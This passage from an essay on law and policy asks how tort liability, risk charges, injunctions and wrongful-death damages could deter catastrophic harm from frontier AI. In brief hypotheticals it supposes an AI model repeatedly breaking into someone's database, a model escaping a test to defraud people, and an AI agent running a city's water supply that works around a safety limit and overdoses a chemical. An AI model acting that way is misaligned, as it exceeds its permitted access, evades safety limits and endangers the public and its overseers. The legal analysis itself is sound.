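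An intrusion can also reveal a serious flaw without giving anyone a good claim for damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into someone's online database. The model destroys nothing, but the owner spends a lot of money investigating and keeping it out. If the law treated the model as an agent, the model might have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. He thinks the owner would have no remedy in tort, citing the 2003 California decision *Intel v. Hamidi*. He suggests that courts could borrow from the anti-hacking statute to create a new duty of care.

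This is a gap in Weil's proposal. Punitive damages require a successful claim, so a developer could owe nothing in tort for an intrusion that exposed exactly the tendency people fear. Hanson's M would keep damages above zero even when the harm was tiny, but the owner would first need a right to sue.

Injuries to people do lead to lawsuits. The families of people who killed themselves, allegedly after encouragement from a chatbot, have sued several developers. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. A developer that lost such a case might test its next model for longer, which could also catch other dangers. But paying for one disaster doesn't guarantee that a company will prevent the next. PG&E paid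 for its gas explosion and later caused the Camp Fire.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's alternative, which does not depend on near misses, is a compulsory indemnity program run by the state. Every developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. He measures size by effective compute, the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.

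The fee for a training run would depend on two estimates. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. In a regular survey, perhaps yearly, experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause each one. In the simplest version, the fee is the sum of the expected harms. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1% and the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.01%, each adds $1 billion, and the fee is $2 billion.

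The developers would want to give low answers. Trout's main protection against this is a payment method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own estimate and predict what the others will say. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of the experts answer "1 in 1,000" and they had predicted only 10% would, that answer earns a high score. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so an honest answer is usually the one most likely to beat the predictions.

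This works only if most respondents are honest, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He might also ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Each developer's answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, which it has no selfish reason to keep low. To stop developers from agreeing to give low answers, he would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

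The fee has a big advantage over a lawsuit because the state collects it before a catastrophe can destroy the courts. But it is no longer liability, and Trout says it can also be seen as a tax on risk. He prefers it to Weil's punitive damages partly because courts' estimates would be erratic, which might make good lawyers a safer investment for developers than safety research.

Weil told Filan that he objects to such taxes because they treat all developers alike. A carbon tax works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ enormously in risk, depending on how carefully their developers built them. Trout similarly criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants used to pay, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to reduce risk in any other way. A fee based on compute seems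 to have the same problem, because a developer that takes more care pays less only if the experts lower their estimates for every run of that size. Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, matching the developers' own contributions and giving extra to projects that several of them support.

Extinction is hard to price under either proposal. At the official value of a life, a one in a million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $110 billion, and paying that would use up most of the $131 billion that Anthropic had before its share sale. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1.1 trillion, so Trout's fee would amount to a ban and Weil's award would bankrupt the company before it had paid for the risk. At 1 in 100 million, it is $1.1 billion, which a leading developer could treat as an ordinary expense. The result therefore depends on whether experts can tell these probabilities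 apart for an event that has never happened, and there is little reason to think they can.

### Centerpiece, gap-filler or neither

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, say they would probably choose regulation if forced to pick between the two. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards. They point out that courts sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous.

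They also argue, more importantly for extinction, that liability leaves each developer to judge its own risk, so the companies that release models most eagerly will be the ones that think their models safest, "however irrationally". Suppose five developers have similar models, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, and their own estimates range from 0.01% to 1%. The threat of damages may stop the four most worried developers but not the one with the lowest estimate, which is a tenth of the true risk. After an ordinary accident, that company would pay damages and perhaps learn from its mistake. Extinction would allow no such correction, which is a good reason for minimum standards that apply to every developer, whatever it believes about its own risk.

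Weil replies that regulators face a harder task than juries. A regulator has to know, before anything goes wrong, both how large the risk is and which measures would reduce it, while a jury only has to estimate the size of the risk after a failure has revealed something about it. This is a strong argument when the courts survive the failure. For harms that would end the courts, it depends on the near-miss damages that Weil doesn't expect judges to allow. Until a legislature acts, liability protects against extinction mainly through precautions that also reduce smaller harms.

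Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that tort law is a poor way to govern the development of frontier AI. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, because its service has so many uses that making it pay for every misuse would be like making it pay for the harms of civilization. Tort liability also depends partly on whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable to a company that sells it. He adds that plaintiffs will sue the richest company and that randomly chosen juries could end up setting the first safety standards.

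Phone companies are not expected to listen for criminals, but Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, which weakens the comparison between the two. His argument is also mainly about misuse by customers. He accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and started defrauding people, and that case is much closer than customer misuse to the loss of control that could end in extinction.

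Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers that meet their safety standards. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be immune from tort suits over misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Certification happens before any harm, so it could in principle cover safeguards against extinction. However, the reward for joining is protection from lawsuits, and nobody will sue a developer over extinction. Ball also wants the certifiers to focus on physical injury and property loss.

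The two sides have since moved closer together. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that advocates of liability "have a point" when they say it could push companies to compete on safety. In July 2025, he and Ramakrishnan wrote together that a chief task of frontier AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

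Ramakrishnan has become more doubtful about tort law. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he called liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". One of his reasons is that a company waiting for a ruinous judgment has little left to lose. If it has $131 billion and expects to owe $120 billion, it can lose only another $11 billion in the next disaster, and rushing out a more powerful model may be its best chance of survival. Near-miss damages on the scale Weil proposes could put developers in this position more often.

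Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. They could require extra damages from a developer that loses a lawsuit if it had not hired independent investigators or had skipped a precaution a comparable developer was using. After some catastrophes, they could make its directors and officers pay as well. But each of these penalties depends on a successful lawsuit, so he concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce their risks beforehand, with independent parties checking that they do.

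## Liability for imposing a risk when no harm has occurred

Every penalty that Ramakrishnan suggests depends on a harm that has already happened. A court could instead make a firm pay for the risk it creates, while people are still alive to sue. Suppose a firm's work creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $10 trillion loss. The court would order the firm to pay the expected harm, $10 million, for every year the risk lasts. Many firms could pay that amount, though none could pay $10 trillion.

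Suppose the firm has $100 billion and could halve the danger for $1 million a year. If it expects to pay only after a catastrophe, the precaution reduces its expected liability by about $50,000 a year, so the firm won't take it. Under the yearly charge, the precaution saves the firm $5 million a year, which equals the precaution's value to society, as long as the court lowers the charge to reflect the reduced danger.

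### What the charge needs

To set the charge, a court needs the probability of the catastrophe, and nobody has a good estimate for frontier AI. Someone also needs a reason to sue. If the $10 trillion loss would fall on everyone in the United States, each person's share of the $10 million annual charge is about three cents. Nobody would sue for that, and a class action on behalf of the whole population would be expensive relative to the $10 million at stake. A court could send the money to a public fund, since the firm's incentive doesn't depend on who receives it, but someone would still need a reason to bring the case.

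Finally, the court needs a rule against charging twice. Suppose a firm has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm and could pay for it. If it owed a risk charge of $10 million a year and also full damages after an accident, its expected payments would be twice the expected harm, and it would buy precautions that cost more than they save. The obvious fix is for people who accept payment for the risk to give up their later claim. For the $10 trillion catastrophe the rule hardly matters, because damages limited to the firm's $100 billion add only $100,000 a year to its expected bill.

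The best-known proposal for liability based on risk alone is Glen Robinson's *Probabilistic Causation and Compensation for Tortious Risk* (1985). Robinson had in mind toxic exposures, where illness may appear decades later, and not catastrophes that would leave no courts. According to Vincent's *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, Robinson argued in a later chapter that damages should equal the value of the risk and be available only while the danger remained. William Landes and Richard Posner also supported suits for exposure. Susan Rose-Ackerman proposed similar "ex ante suits" for cases such as a landowner's new dam that might flood the farms downstream.

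Robinson's critics say that people who never fall ill would get a windfall, while those who do would get far too little. He replies that everyone who is paid can use the money to buy insurance. That could work for cancer, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, so in that case the charge could be justified only by deterrence.

Another worry is that early suits could use up a firm's assets before the sickest victims reach court. Miceli and Segerson (2001), in *Do Exposure Suits Produce a Race to File?*, model the choice between suing at exposure and waiting to see if illness develops. Suppose a chemical leak gives someone a 10% chance of an illness that would cost $1 million, and a lawsuit costs $20,000. Suing now yields $80,000 after costs. Waiting yields an expected $98,000, because the victim pays for a lawsuit only if the illness develops. But if the victim expects the firm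 to have only enough left to pay half, waiting yields $48,000, and suing now is better. Miceli and Segerson find that when the firm could pay everyone who falls ill, having all the victims wait is always a stable outcome and leaves them all better off. A rush to court that bankrupts the firm is sometimes possible too.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Tort law generally compensates only people who have suffered harm, so several philosophers have asked whether being put at risk is itself a harm. Most have said no, according to Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs*, which defends the minority view that it is.

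Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that imposing a risk on someone harms them even if no injury follows. Other things being equal, people want to avoid a chance of injury, just as they want a chance of some benefit. She writes that "agents have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks" (quoted in Rowe, *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, 2021). Imposing a risk damages that interest and so makes the person worse off. She means objective risk, roughly the frequency with which such conduct injures people.

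Stephen Perry disagrees in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003). He treats harm as a worsening of one of a person's core interests, such as health, life or freedom of movement. People also have an interest in others not endangering them, but only because danger can lead to injury. Perry calls this a second-order interest and thinks that setting it back is not in itself a harm. A right can still protect that interest, so endangering someone may violate their rights without harming them.

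John Oberdiek takes a position between these two. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone by interfering with a "nonmaterial autonomy interest". People need a range of acceptable options to run their own lives, and a risk can remove some of them. A hidden trap on a path, for example, removes the option of walking there safely. He accepts that some risks are too remote to matter, such as a trap in a distant forest that the person will never visit.

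The law professor Anthony Sebok, writing on the review site Jotwell, put a case to Oberdiek that tests all three accounts. A woman is eating dinner at home. A stranger points a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet at her and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, the stranger leaves, and she never finds out.

On Finkelstein's account, the stranger harmed the diner because she would have wanted not to face that chance of death. Thomas Rowe uses the example of a gun wired to a lottery machine to object that it's hard to say when the harm happened. There is no risk before the stranger acts or after the chamber comes up empty. In between, a guardian who knew that the chamber was empty would pay nothing to have the gun taken away. Someone could reply that nobody knew this and that an ordinary guardian would pay a great deal. But Rowe argues that the harm would then depend on what people believe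 about the gun, and other people's beliefs don't set back the diner's interests.

Oberdiek's account has trouble with the same case. Sebok asks what happened to the diner's autonomy once the danger had passed, since she had the same options as before. A commenter on the review compares a gun that will kill a seated man only if he stays still, which removes one of his options, with a device that will kill him if he moves, which removes all the others. The device seems much worse on Oberdiek's account, but the gun is the greater threat to a man who plans to stay in his chair.

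Perry's answer fits the case best. The stranger did not harm the diner but did violate her right not to be shot at. The lack of harm need not rule out a risk charge, because tort law already protects some rights without requiring harm. For example, a landowner can sue a trespasser who damaged nothing, though usually for a token sum. A legislature could set a larger sum for endangering people without first deciding that risk is harm.

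Perry (2007), in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, also raises a difficulty that matters more in court. Perry argues that the size of a risk depends on what a person in the actor's position ought to have known, which is partly a moral question and not a plain scientific fact. Everybody can agree that the risk with a revolver is one in six, but before a judge could say how large the risk from a frontier AI model was, the judge would have to decide how much the developer should have found out.

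### The general rule and medical monitoring

Courts mostly agree with Perry. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023, a different Perry) notes that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law. If a driver runs a red light and misses everyone, nobody can sue for negligence.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had breathed asbestos dust while working for the railroad and feared, with some cause, that he would get cancer, though his checkups showed no disease. The Court held that he could not recover for his fear under the federal law on railroad workers' injuries unless he developed symptoms. It also refused him a lump sum to pay for future checkups. Justice Breyer noted that tens of millions of people might have had exposures that could justify some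 kind of monitoring, so the potential liability had no clear limit.

Some state courts make polluters pay for checkups. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), chemicals from a town landfill had contaminated residents' wells. A jury awarded $8,204,500 for medical surveillance, an appeals court struck out the award, and the Supreme Court restored it. The award averages about $24,000 for each of the 339 residents mentioned in ELR's summary of the case. But the court refused to compensate the residents for the increased risk of disease itself, because nobody had quantified it. For future cases, it preferred a court-supervised fund that would pay for checkups as people had them.

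Two years later, in *Mauro v. Raymark*, the New Jersey Supreme Court (1989) held that a man who already showed signs of asbestos damage could collect for his risk of cancer only if he showed that he would probably get it. Under that test, a 60% risk can support an award for the whole disease, but a 10% or one-in-a-million risk supports none.

*Bower v. Westinghouse* (1999), from West Virginia's highest court, went furthest in favor of plaintiffs. They must show that the defendant's wrongdoing significantly exposed them to a proven hazard, that the exposure raised their risk of serious disease enough to make special tests reasonably necessary, and that useful tests exist. They don't have to be ill or show that illness is likely.

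Several courts have since refused to follow. In 2020 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a claim by Chicago residents who said that work on the city's water mains had raised their risk of lead poisoning. In 2023 the highest courts of New Hampshire and Delaware both held that a raised risk of disease isn't an injury. The New Hampshire case concerned PFOA, the chemical that DuPont used, and the Delaware case concerned emissions of a carcinogenic gas. In 2022, by contrast, Vermont's legislature gave people exposed to toxic substances a right to sue for the cost of medical monitoring.

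Even the states most generous to plaintiffs allow recovery for an expense that the risk creates, not for the risk itself. Similarly, if an engineered virus leaked from a laboratory and infected nobody, the neighbors might recover the cost of testing for it. The damages would depend on the price of the tests, not on how many people the virus could have killed.

In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Sheila Scheuerman argues that exposure to risk does not set back anyone's interests and that neither utilitarian nor justice-based theories of private law support compensating people for it. She also finds courts "intractably divided" on whether people can sue over a product defect that hasn't yet shown itself, a split that encourages plaintiffs to shop for a friendly court.

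### Damages for a lost chance

Courts come closer to putting a dollar value on a probability when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. In a 2013 Minnesota case, experts said that a delayed diagnosis had cut a girl's chance of surviving cancer from 60% to 40%, and the state's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. If a court valued the whole loss at $5 million, the lost 20 percentage points would be worth $1 million. England's highest court rejected such a claim in 1987, but Sebok notes that a growing number of American states have accepted them.

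Robinson argued that gaining a chance of something bad is the mirror image of losing a chance of something good, so courts that compensate one should compensate the other. Nicole Vincent replies with the example of a room with four doors, one leading to safety and three to lions. Locking the safe door guarantees that the person inside will be harmed, while unlocking another lion's door only makes a bad choice more likely. She concludes that lost-chance patients have really lost something, because they can no longer recover by the time they sue. This doesn't fully fit the Minnesota girl, who still had a 40% chance of recovery. But she already had cancer, whereas a person living near a dangerous laboratory may be healthy.

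The closest American precedent for Robinson's charge also involved an existing injury. In 1990 Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed a woman to collect for an 8% to 16% chance of a future bowel obstruction after a doctor had damaged her intestine. Lord Hoffmann's language went further in the English asbestos case *Barker v. Corus* (2006). He described the damage as the risk of cancer, though the victims had already developed it. Turton (2014) argues that this makes little sense, because risk concerns the future and a court deciding what caused a cancer has to examine the past. Parliament reversed the decision's effect for those victims within months.

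### Stopping the danger instead

A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to do or not do something. A judge can grant one against a threatened nuisance, meaning a use of land that is likely to harm the neighbors or the public. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which can bring daily fines or jail.

An injunction can work where damages can't. The order doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay, because it prevents the harm instead of compensating for it. A manager who thinks the disaster is impossible must still obey it. An injunction also works against extinction, as long as someone sues in time. The judge can order one precaution, such as isolating a test system, and let the rest of the work continue.

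Courts want to be fairly sure of the danger before they act against a risk that has not yet caused harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste dump above an old coal mine and making the company remove the waste, because it found that serious harm was highly probable. In a concurrence, Justice Howard Ryan argued that the more severe the potential harm, the lower the probability needed to justify an order.

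Without such a scale, a court may reject a claim because the probability of harm is small. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the power company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake flood, in proportion to its share of the world's emissions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, accepted that the law could in principle make a large emitter pay for prevention. It rejected his claim because it found only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach the house within 30 years. That is roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, more than 300 times the risk in the opening example. But only one house was at risk, and on Ryan's scale a $10 trillion loss should count for much more.

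No American court has applied the scale to a worldwide catastrophe. Two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's successor to the machine that worried Posner, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, holding that speculative fear did not give them standing.

An injunction can also do more harm than it prevents. If a project is worth $1 billion a year and its expected harm is $10 million, stopping it would be a bad mistake, whereas a $10 million charge would let it continue. Federal courts usually require a plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial to put up security for the defendant's losses, and neighbors of an AI developer could not afford that security. Outsiders cannot seek an injunction against a danger they do not know about, and a developer can keep an unreleased model secret. An injunction also binds only the company in court. In the earlier race between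 two firms, the total risk stayed at 5% when one firm withdrew.

### A tax or a license without a regulator

The most serious objection is that both remedies have courts do the work of legislatures and regulators. A yearly charge for a risk that everyone shares is a tax, and an order forbidding a company to train a model until a judge is satisfied amounts to a licensing requirement. A legislature that wanted either would set up an expert agency and apply one rule to every developer, whereas courts decide cases one at a time, as plaintiffs bring them. One jury might put the risk of a $10 trillion loss at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100 million, so one company could owe $10 million and a similar one $100,000. Two courts could also charge the same company for the same risk.

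Supporters can reply that judges already do much of this. They weigh uncertain dangers when someone asks for an injunction, and in *Wilsonville* the court closed a dump that the state's environmental agency had licensed. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents that a regulator might never see. Because a court looks at one company's conduct, it can charge a careful developer less than a careless one of the same size, which a fee based on computing power can't easily do.

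This reply works better for injunctions than for the charge. To grant an injunction, a judge has to decide only that a danger is grave enough and that a particular measure would reduce it, whereas setting the charge requires calculating a figure for the danger every year for every developer. A legislature willing to authorize that would do better to adopt a state-run fee like Trout's, which at least covers the whole industry at once.

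## Who could sue, and for what losses, after mass death

If nobody charges a developer for the risk in advance, its liability depends on what people can claim afterwards. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic kills a million Americans, but the courts and the developer survive. At the official value of $13.7 million per life, the loss is $13.7 trillion. Courts would award far less, even against a company that could pay any sum.

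### What a death costs the defendant

At common law, a person's right to sue ended when they died, so killing someone could cost a wrongdoer less than injuring them. State legislatures began to change this in the nineteenth century, and most states now allow a wrongful-death claim, a survival claim, or both. A wrongful-death claim compensates close relatives, usually the spouse and children, for their own losses. A survival claim belongs to the victim's estate and covers the victim's losses between the injury and the death, such as lost wages, medical bills and pain.

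Relatives can recover the support the victim would have given them. Most states also compensate them for lost companionship but not for grief, according to a draft Restatement quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2023). When a child dies, the parents can claim the money they expected the child to contribute, minus the cost of raising the child (Lens, 2020, *Children, Wrongful Death, and Punitive Damages*). For most families today that amount is negative, so most states also compensate parents for the lost relationship, though many cap the award.

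In most states, neither a wrongful death claim nor a survival claim covers what the victim's life was worth to the victim. If a retired woman of 78 with no husband or children, who lives on her savings, dies after five days in the hospital, her estate might recover $40,000 for medical bills, $100,000 for her pain and $10,000 for the funeral. The total is about 1% of the official value of a life. If she had died instantly, her estate could claim only the funeral costs.

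The rules can also reduce a company's liability when families die together. Suppose a man of 40 gives his wife and two children $50,000 a year of support. Over 25 years, discounted at 3%, that is worth about $870,000. If a jury adds $500,000 for each survivor's lost companionship, and his estate recovers $150,000, the company owes about $2.5 million for his death. If the epidemic kills all four, and no other relative has a claim, only the estates can sue. At $150,000 each, they would collect $600,000, about three-quarters less than the company would owe if only the man had died.

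Some states reduce this problem by letting the estate claim the victim's lost future income, minus living expenses. That would help in the father's case but not in the retired woman's.

### Paying for the life itself

In *Dollars and Death* (2004), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein set out the standard argument for closing the gap. In a sample of American cases from 2001, the average award for a death was about $3.8 million and the median was $961,000. Federal agencies at the time valued a life at around $6 million. After allowing for a few huge verdicts and for cuts after trial, Posner and Sunstein concluded that awards were usually well under $3 million. Awards were also erratic. The death of a 77-year-old brought $10,000 in one case, and the death of an 81-year-old brought $1.75 million in another.

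Posner and Sunstein would award damages for the lost life itself, starting from the figure agencies use to value a life, so that a company expects to pay what the people it endangers would pay to avoid the risk. The money could go to the family or even to the government. They would add several hundred thousand dollars for each dependent, and they estimated that average awards would at least double.

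The agency figures used in the proposal may not fit catastrophes. They come mostly from jobs with a yearly risk of death between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, whereas a 0.1% chance of killing a million Americans exposes each of them to a risk of about 3 in a million. People may also pay more to avoid a death they dread. Posner and Sunstein would let awards vary with the victim's wealth, because richer people pay more to avoid risk, and this would make it cheaper to endanger the poor.

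Posner and Sunstein counted only five states that paid for the lost life itself: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Georgia also lets relatives recover the "full value of the life" of the dead person, according to Justia's *2021 Georgia Code* (2021). The sums can be small. AAEFE's *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury* lists federal awards of about $71,000, $81,000, $400,000 and $600,000 under the Arkansas statute. The Arkansas Supreme Court has also required estates to offer some evidence that the victim valued being alive.

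Elsewhere, courts tend to reason that only the living can be compensated. According to a review on Jotwell, common-law courts have shown little inclination to change this rule, so reform probably depends on legislatures. Weil, who wants that reform for AI, told Filan that the failure to compensate the dead is a "weird quirk of tort law" that needs fixing regardless and matters more for AI. The rule would also distort his near-miss damages if juries valued the deaths that nearly happened at the usual rate.

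Companies may be copying the low values that courts place on lives. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that firms value lives too low when they weigh safety measures, and that courts' hostility to such calculations discourages firms from making them. He proposes that firms use the official value of a life and that the law protect their risk analyses in court.

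### Losses and victims the courts leave out

A restaurant that closes because of the epidemic usually has no claim, because people generally cannot recover purely economic losses, meaning losses that do not follow from an injury to their own body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), for example, the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had chartered a ship and lost the use of it when a dry dock carelessly damaged the propeller.

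The rule against recovering purely economic losses makes some economic sense for small accidents. If a fire closes the street a restaurant is on, its customers eat elsewhere, and other restaurants gain much of what it loses. An epidemic that closes every restaurant destroys output that no other restaurant replaces, so the rule excludes a real cost from liability. Congress made an exception for oil spills, so businesses with no oil on their property could claim against BP. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic injuries caused by AI models.

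Families would also have to prove which system was responsible. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, says that many AI harms should be traceable to one system, unlike the effects of a ton of carbon dioxide. That seems right for an agent that breaks into a network and leaves records, but it is less clear for an epidemic whose planner consulted three chatbots and a model running on a private computer.

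Existing doctrines could help. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) considers market share liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women harmed by a drug that many firms had made to the same formula. Each firm was liable in proportion to its sales. AI models are not identical, though, so a developer's market share would be weak evidence that its model had helped a terrorist. Ramakrishnan proposes using the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help families who know which model was involved but can't explain what went wrong inside it.

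Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose 12,000 people die after getting advice from a medical chatbot, in a group where doctors would have expected 10,000 deaths. The chatbot probably caused 2,000 of the deaths, but each family can show only a 1 in 6 chance that it caused theirs, so every family would lose if it sued alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that combining claims would let courts prove the harm and assign a remedy for the group. The company could then pay for 2,000 deaths, with each family receiving a sixth of the award for one death.

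Foreign victims face different obstacles. An American judge may send their case abroad, as Judge Keenan did with Bhopal. If the case stays, the judge will often apply the damages law of the country where they died. Posner and Sunstein think courts should generally use each country's own value of a life, and the studies they cite estimate India's at $1.2 million to $1.5 million. They argue that Indians who must pay for a safety rule themselves would not want to pay American prices for it. The argument is much weaker when an American company earns the profit and Indians bear only the danger, because low awards give the company a reason to run its risks in poor countries.

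Federal courts hold roughly 2,000 civil jury trials a year, so trying a million death cases one at a time would take about 500 years. Instead, one judge would handle the preliminary stages of the cases together, try a few representative ones and press the parties to settle. A single class action is unlikely. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide asbestos settlement partly because people already ill and people who might fall ill later had conflicting interests.

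If the developer went bankrupt, victims would probably seek compensation from a trust, as PG&E's victims did. Other companies might be less willing to contribute than they were after Lac-Mégantic, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a bankruptcy plan cannot release them from lawsuits by victims who don't consent.

### Standing to sue before the catastrophe

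Bereaved relatives easily meet the requirement of standing, which is mainly an obstacle for people who want to sue before anyone dies. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would probably intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid the surveillance.

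*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is a bigger obstacle to recovering damages for risk alone. The credit agency TransUnion had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the false alerts. The risk that a lender might someday see the reports on the other 6,332 was not enough. The Court added that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction.

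A federal court could perhaps order a dangerous developer to stop, if the danger was imminent enough, but it could not award Robinson's damages for a risk that had caused no other injury. State courts set their own standing rules and hear most tort cases. A developer can often move a large case to federal court, but if the plaintiffs have no standing there, the judge has to send it back to state court.

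### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing, which on some views is most of the loss. Tort law occasionally protects people who did not exist when the defendant acted. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court let a child sue over a transfusion of the wrong blood type given to her mother more than eight years before the birth. But the child had to be born first, and someone who is never born has no estate and no relatives with a claim.

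Young people have had some success in protecting the future from climate change by suing governments, though *Juliana v. United States* failed. In that case, 21 young people asked federal courts to make the government phase out fossil fuels. In 2020, an appeals court accepted that some of them had suffered concrete injuries but ruled, 2–1, that judges could not order such a sweeping policy. The case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

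*Held v. Montana* went better for the plaintiffs because the state's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations. In December 2024 Montana's Supreme Court upheld a ruling for 16 young people and struck down a law that had stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects.

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the national climate law partly unconstitutional because it lacked adequate targets after 2030, leaving young people to make drastic cuts later. The judges recognized that the state has a duty toward future generations but held that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce. In 1993, by contrast, the Philippine Supreme Court let children challenge logging licenses on behalf of "generations yet unborn".

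None of these plaintiffs won damages, and the constitutional duties they relied on bind the state much more clearly than they bind private companies. A legislature could appoint a guardian to sue for future people, much as American bankruptcy courts appoint a representative for people who will develop asbestos diseases later. The guardian would have to sue before extinction, and so would have to seek an injunction or a charge for the risk.

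A guardian who asked for money would then have to argue about discounting. At 3% a year, a loss 500 years away counts for about 1/2,600,000 as much as the same loss today, so the deaths of 8 billion people in 500 years would count as about 3,000 deaths now. If 100 million people would otherwise have been born every year forever, losing all of them would count as losing 3.3 billion lives, fewer than are alive today. At 1%, the same loss would count as 10 billion lives.

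Many philosophers deny that a life matters less because it comes later, even if later money is worth less. Some also deny that a person who never exists has lost anything. A court would have to settle both disputes to value the claim.

### How much the courts would charge

A hypothetical mix of victims gives some idea of the bill for the epidemic. It uses the awards from the examples above.

| Victims | Deaths | Award per death | Total awards | Official value |
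|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surviving dependents | 400,000 | $150,000 | $60 billion | $5.5 trillion |
| Leave a spouse and children | 400,000 | $2.5 million | $1 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| Die with their whole household | 200,000 | $150,000 | $30 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| All | 1,000,000 | $1.09 million | $1.09 trillion | $13.7 trillion |

The awards come to 8% of the official value. If the epidemic also destroyed $7 trillion of output, roughly as much as COVID-19 did, the awards would cover about 5% of the total loss. The mix of victims is invented, and a sympathetic jury could award much more in a single case, but retired people and families who die together would lower the average award under any plausible mix.

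Suppose a developer could pay any judgment and had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing this epidemic. Under strict liability, a precaution that halved that chance would be worth $545 million a year to the developer and $6.85 billion a year to society. If the precaution cost $1 billion a year, the developer would skip it.

Raising awards to the official value would not change what a developer with $131 billion stands to lose here, because either bill would bankrupt it. The reform would matter for smaller disasters. If 20,000 people died, the same mix of awards would total about $22 billion, which the developer could pay and survive. At the official value, it would owe $274 billion and lose its entire $131 billion, about six times as much.

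## Objections from corrective justice and civil recourse

Several proposals for stronger deterrence would make a developer pay one claimant far more than that claimant lost, because most of the people in danger can't sue. Many philosophers of law object that this misunderstands what a tort suit is for. In their view, the court decides what one person owes another, and protecting everyone else is a job for other parts of the law.

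Suppose an AI agent that runs a city's water supply works around a safety limit and adds far too much of a treatment chemical. An engineer notices within minutes and shuts it off, but one resident, Maria, has already drunk the water. Her night in the hospital costs $5,000. A jury finds that the developer carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed the flaw, and that running the flawed agent carried a 1% chance of killing 5,000 of the city's 500,000 people. At the official value of a life, the expected harm was $685 million.

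Under Weil's proposal for near misses, the developer would owe Maria her $5,000 and another $685 million in punitive damages. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The award would therefore depend very little on what happened to Maria.

### What one wrongdoer owes one victim

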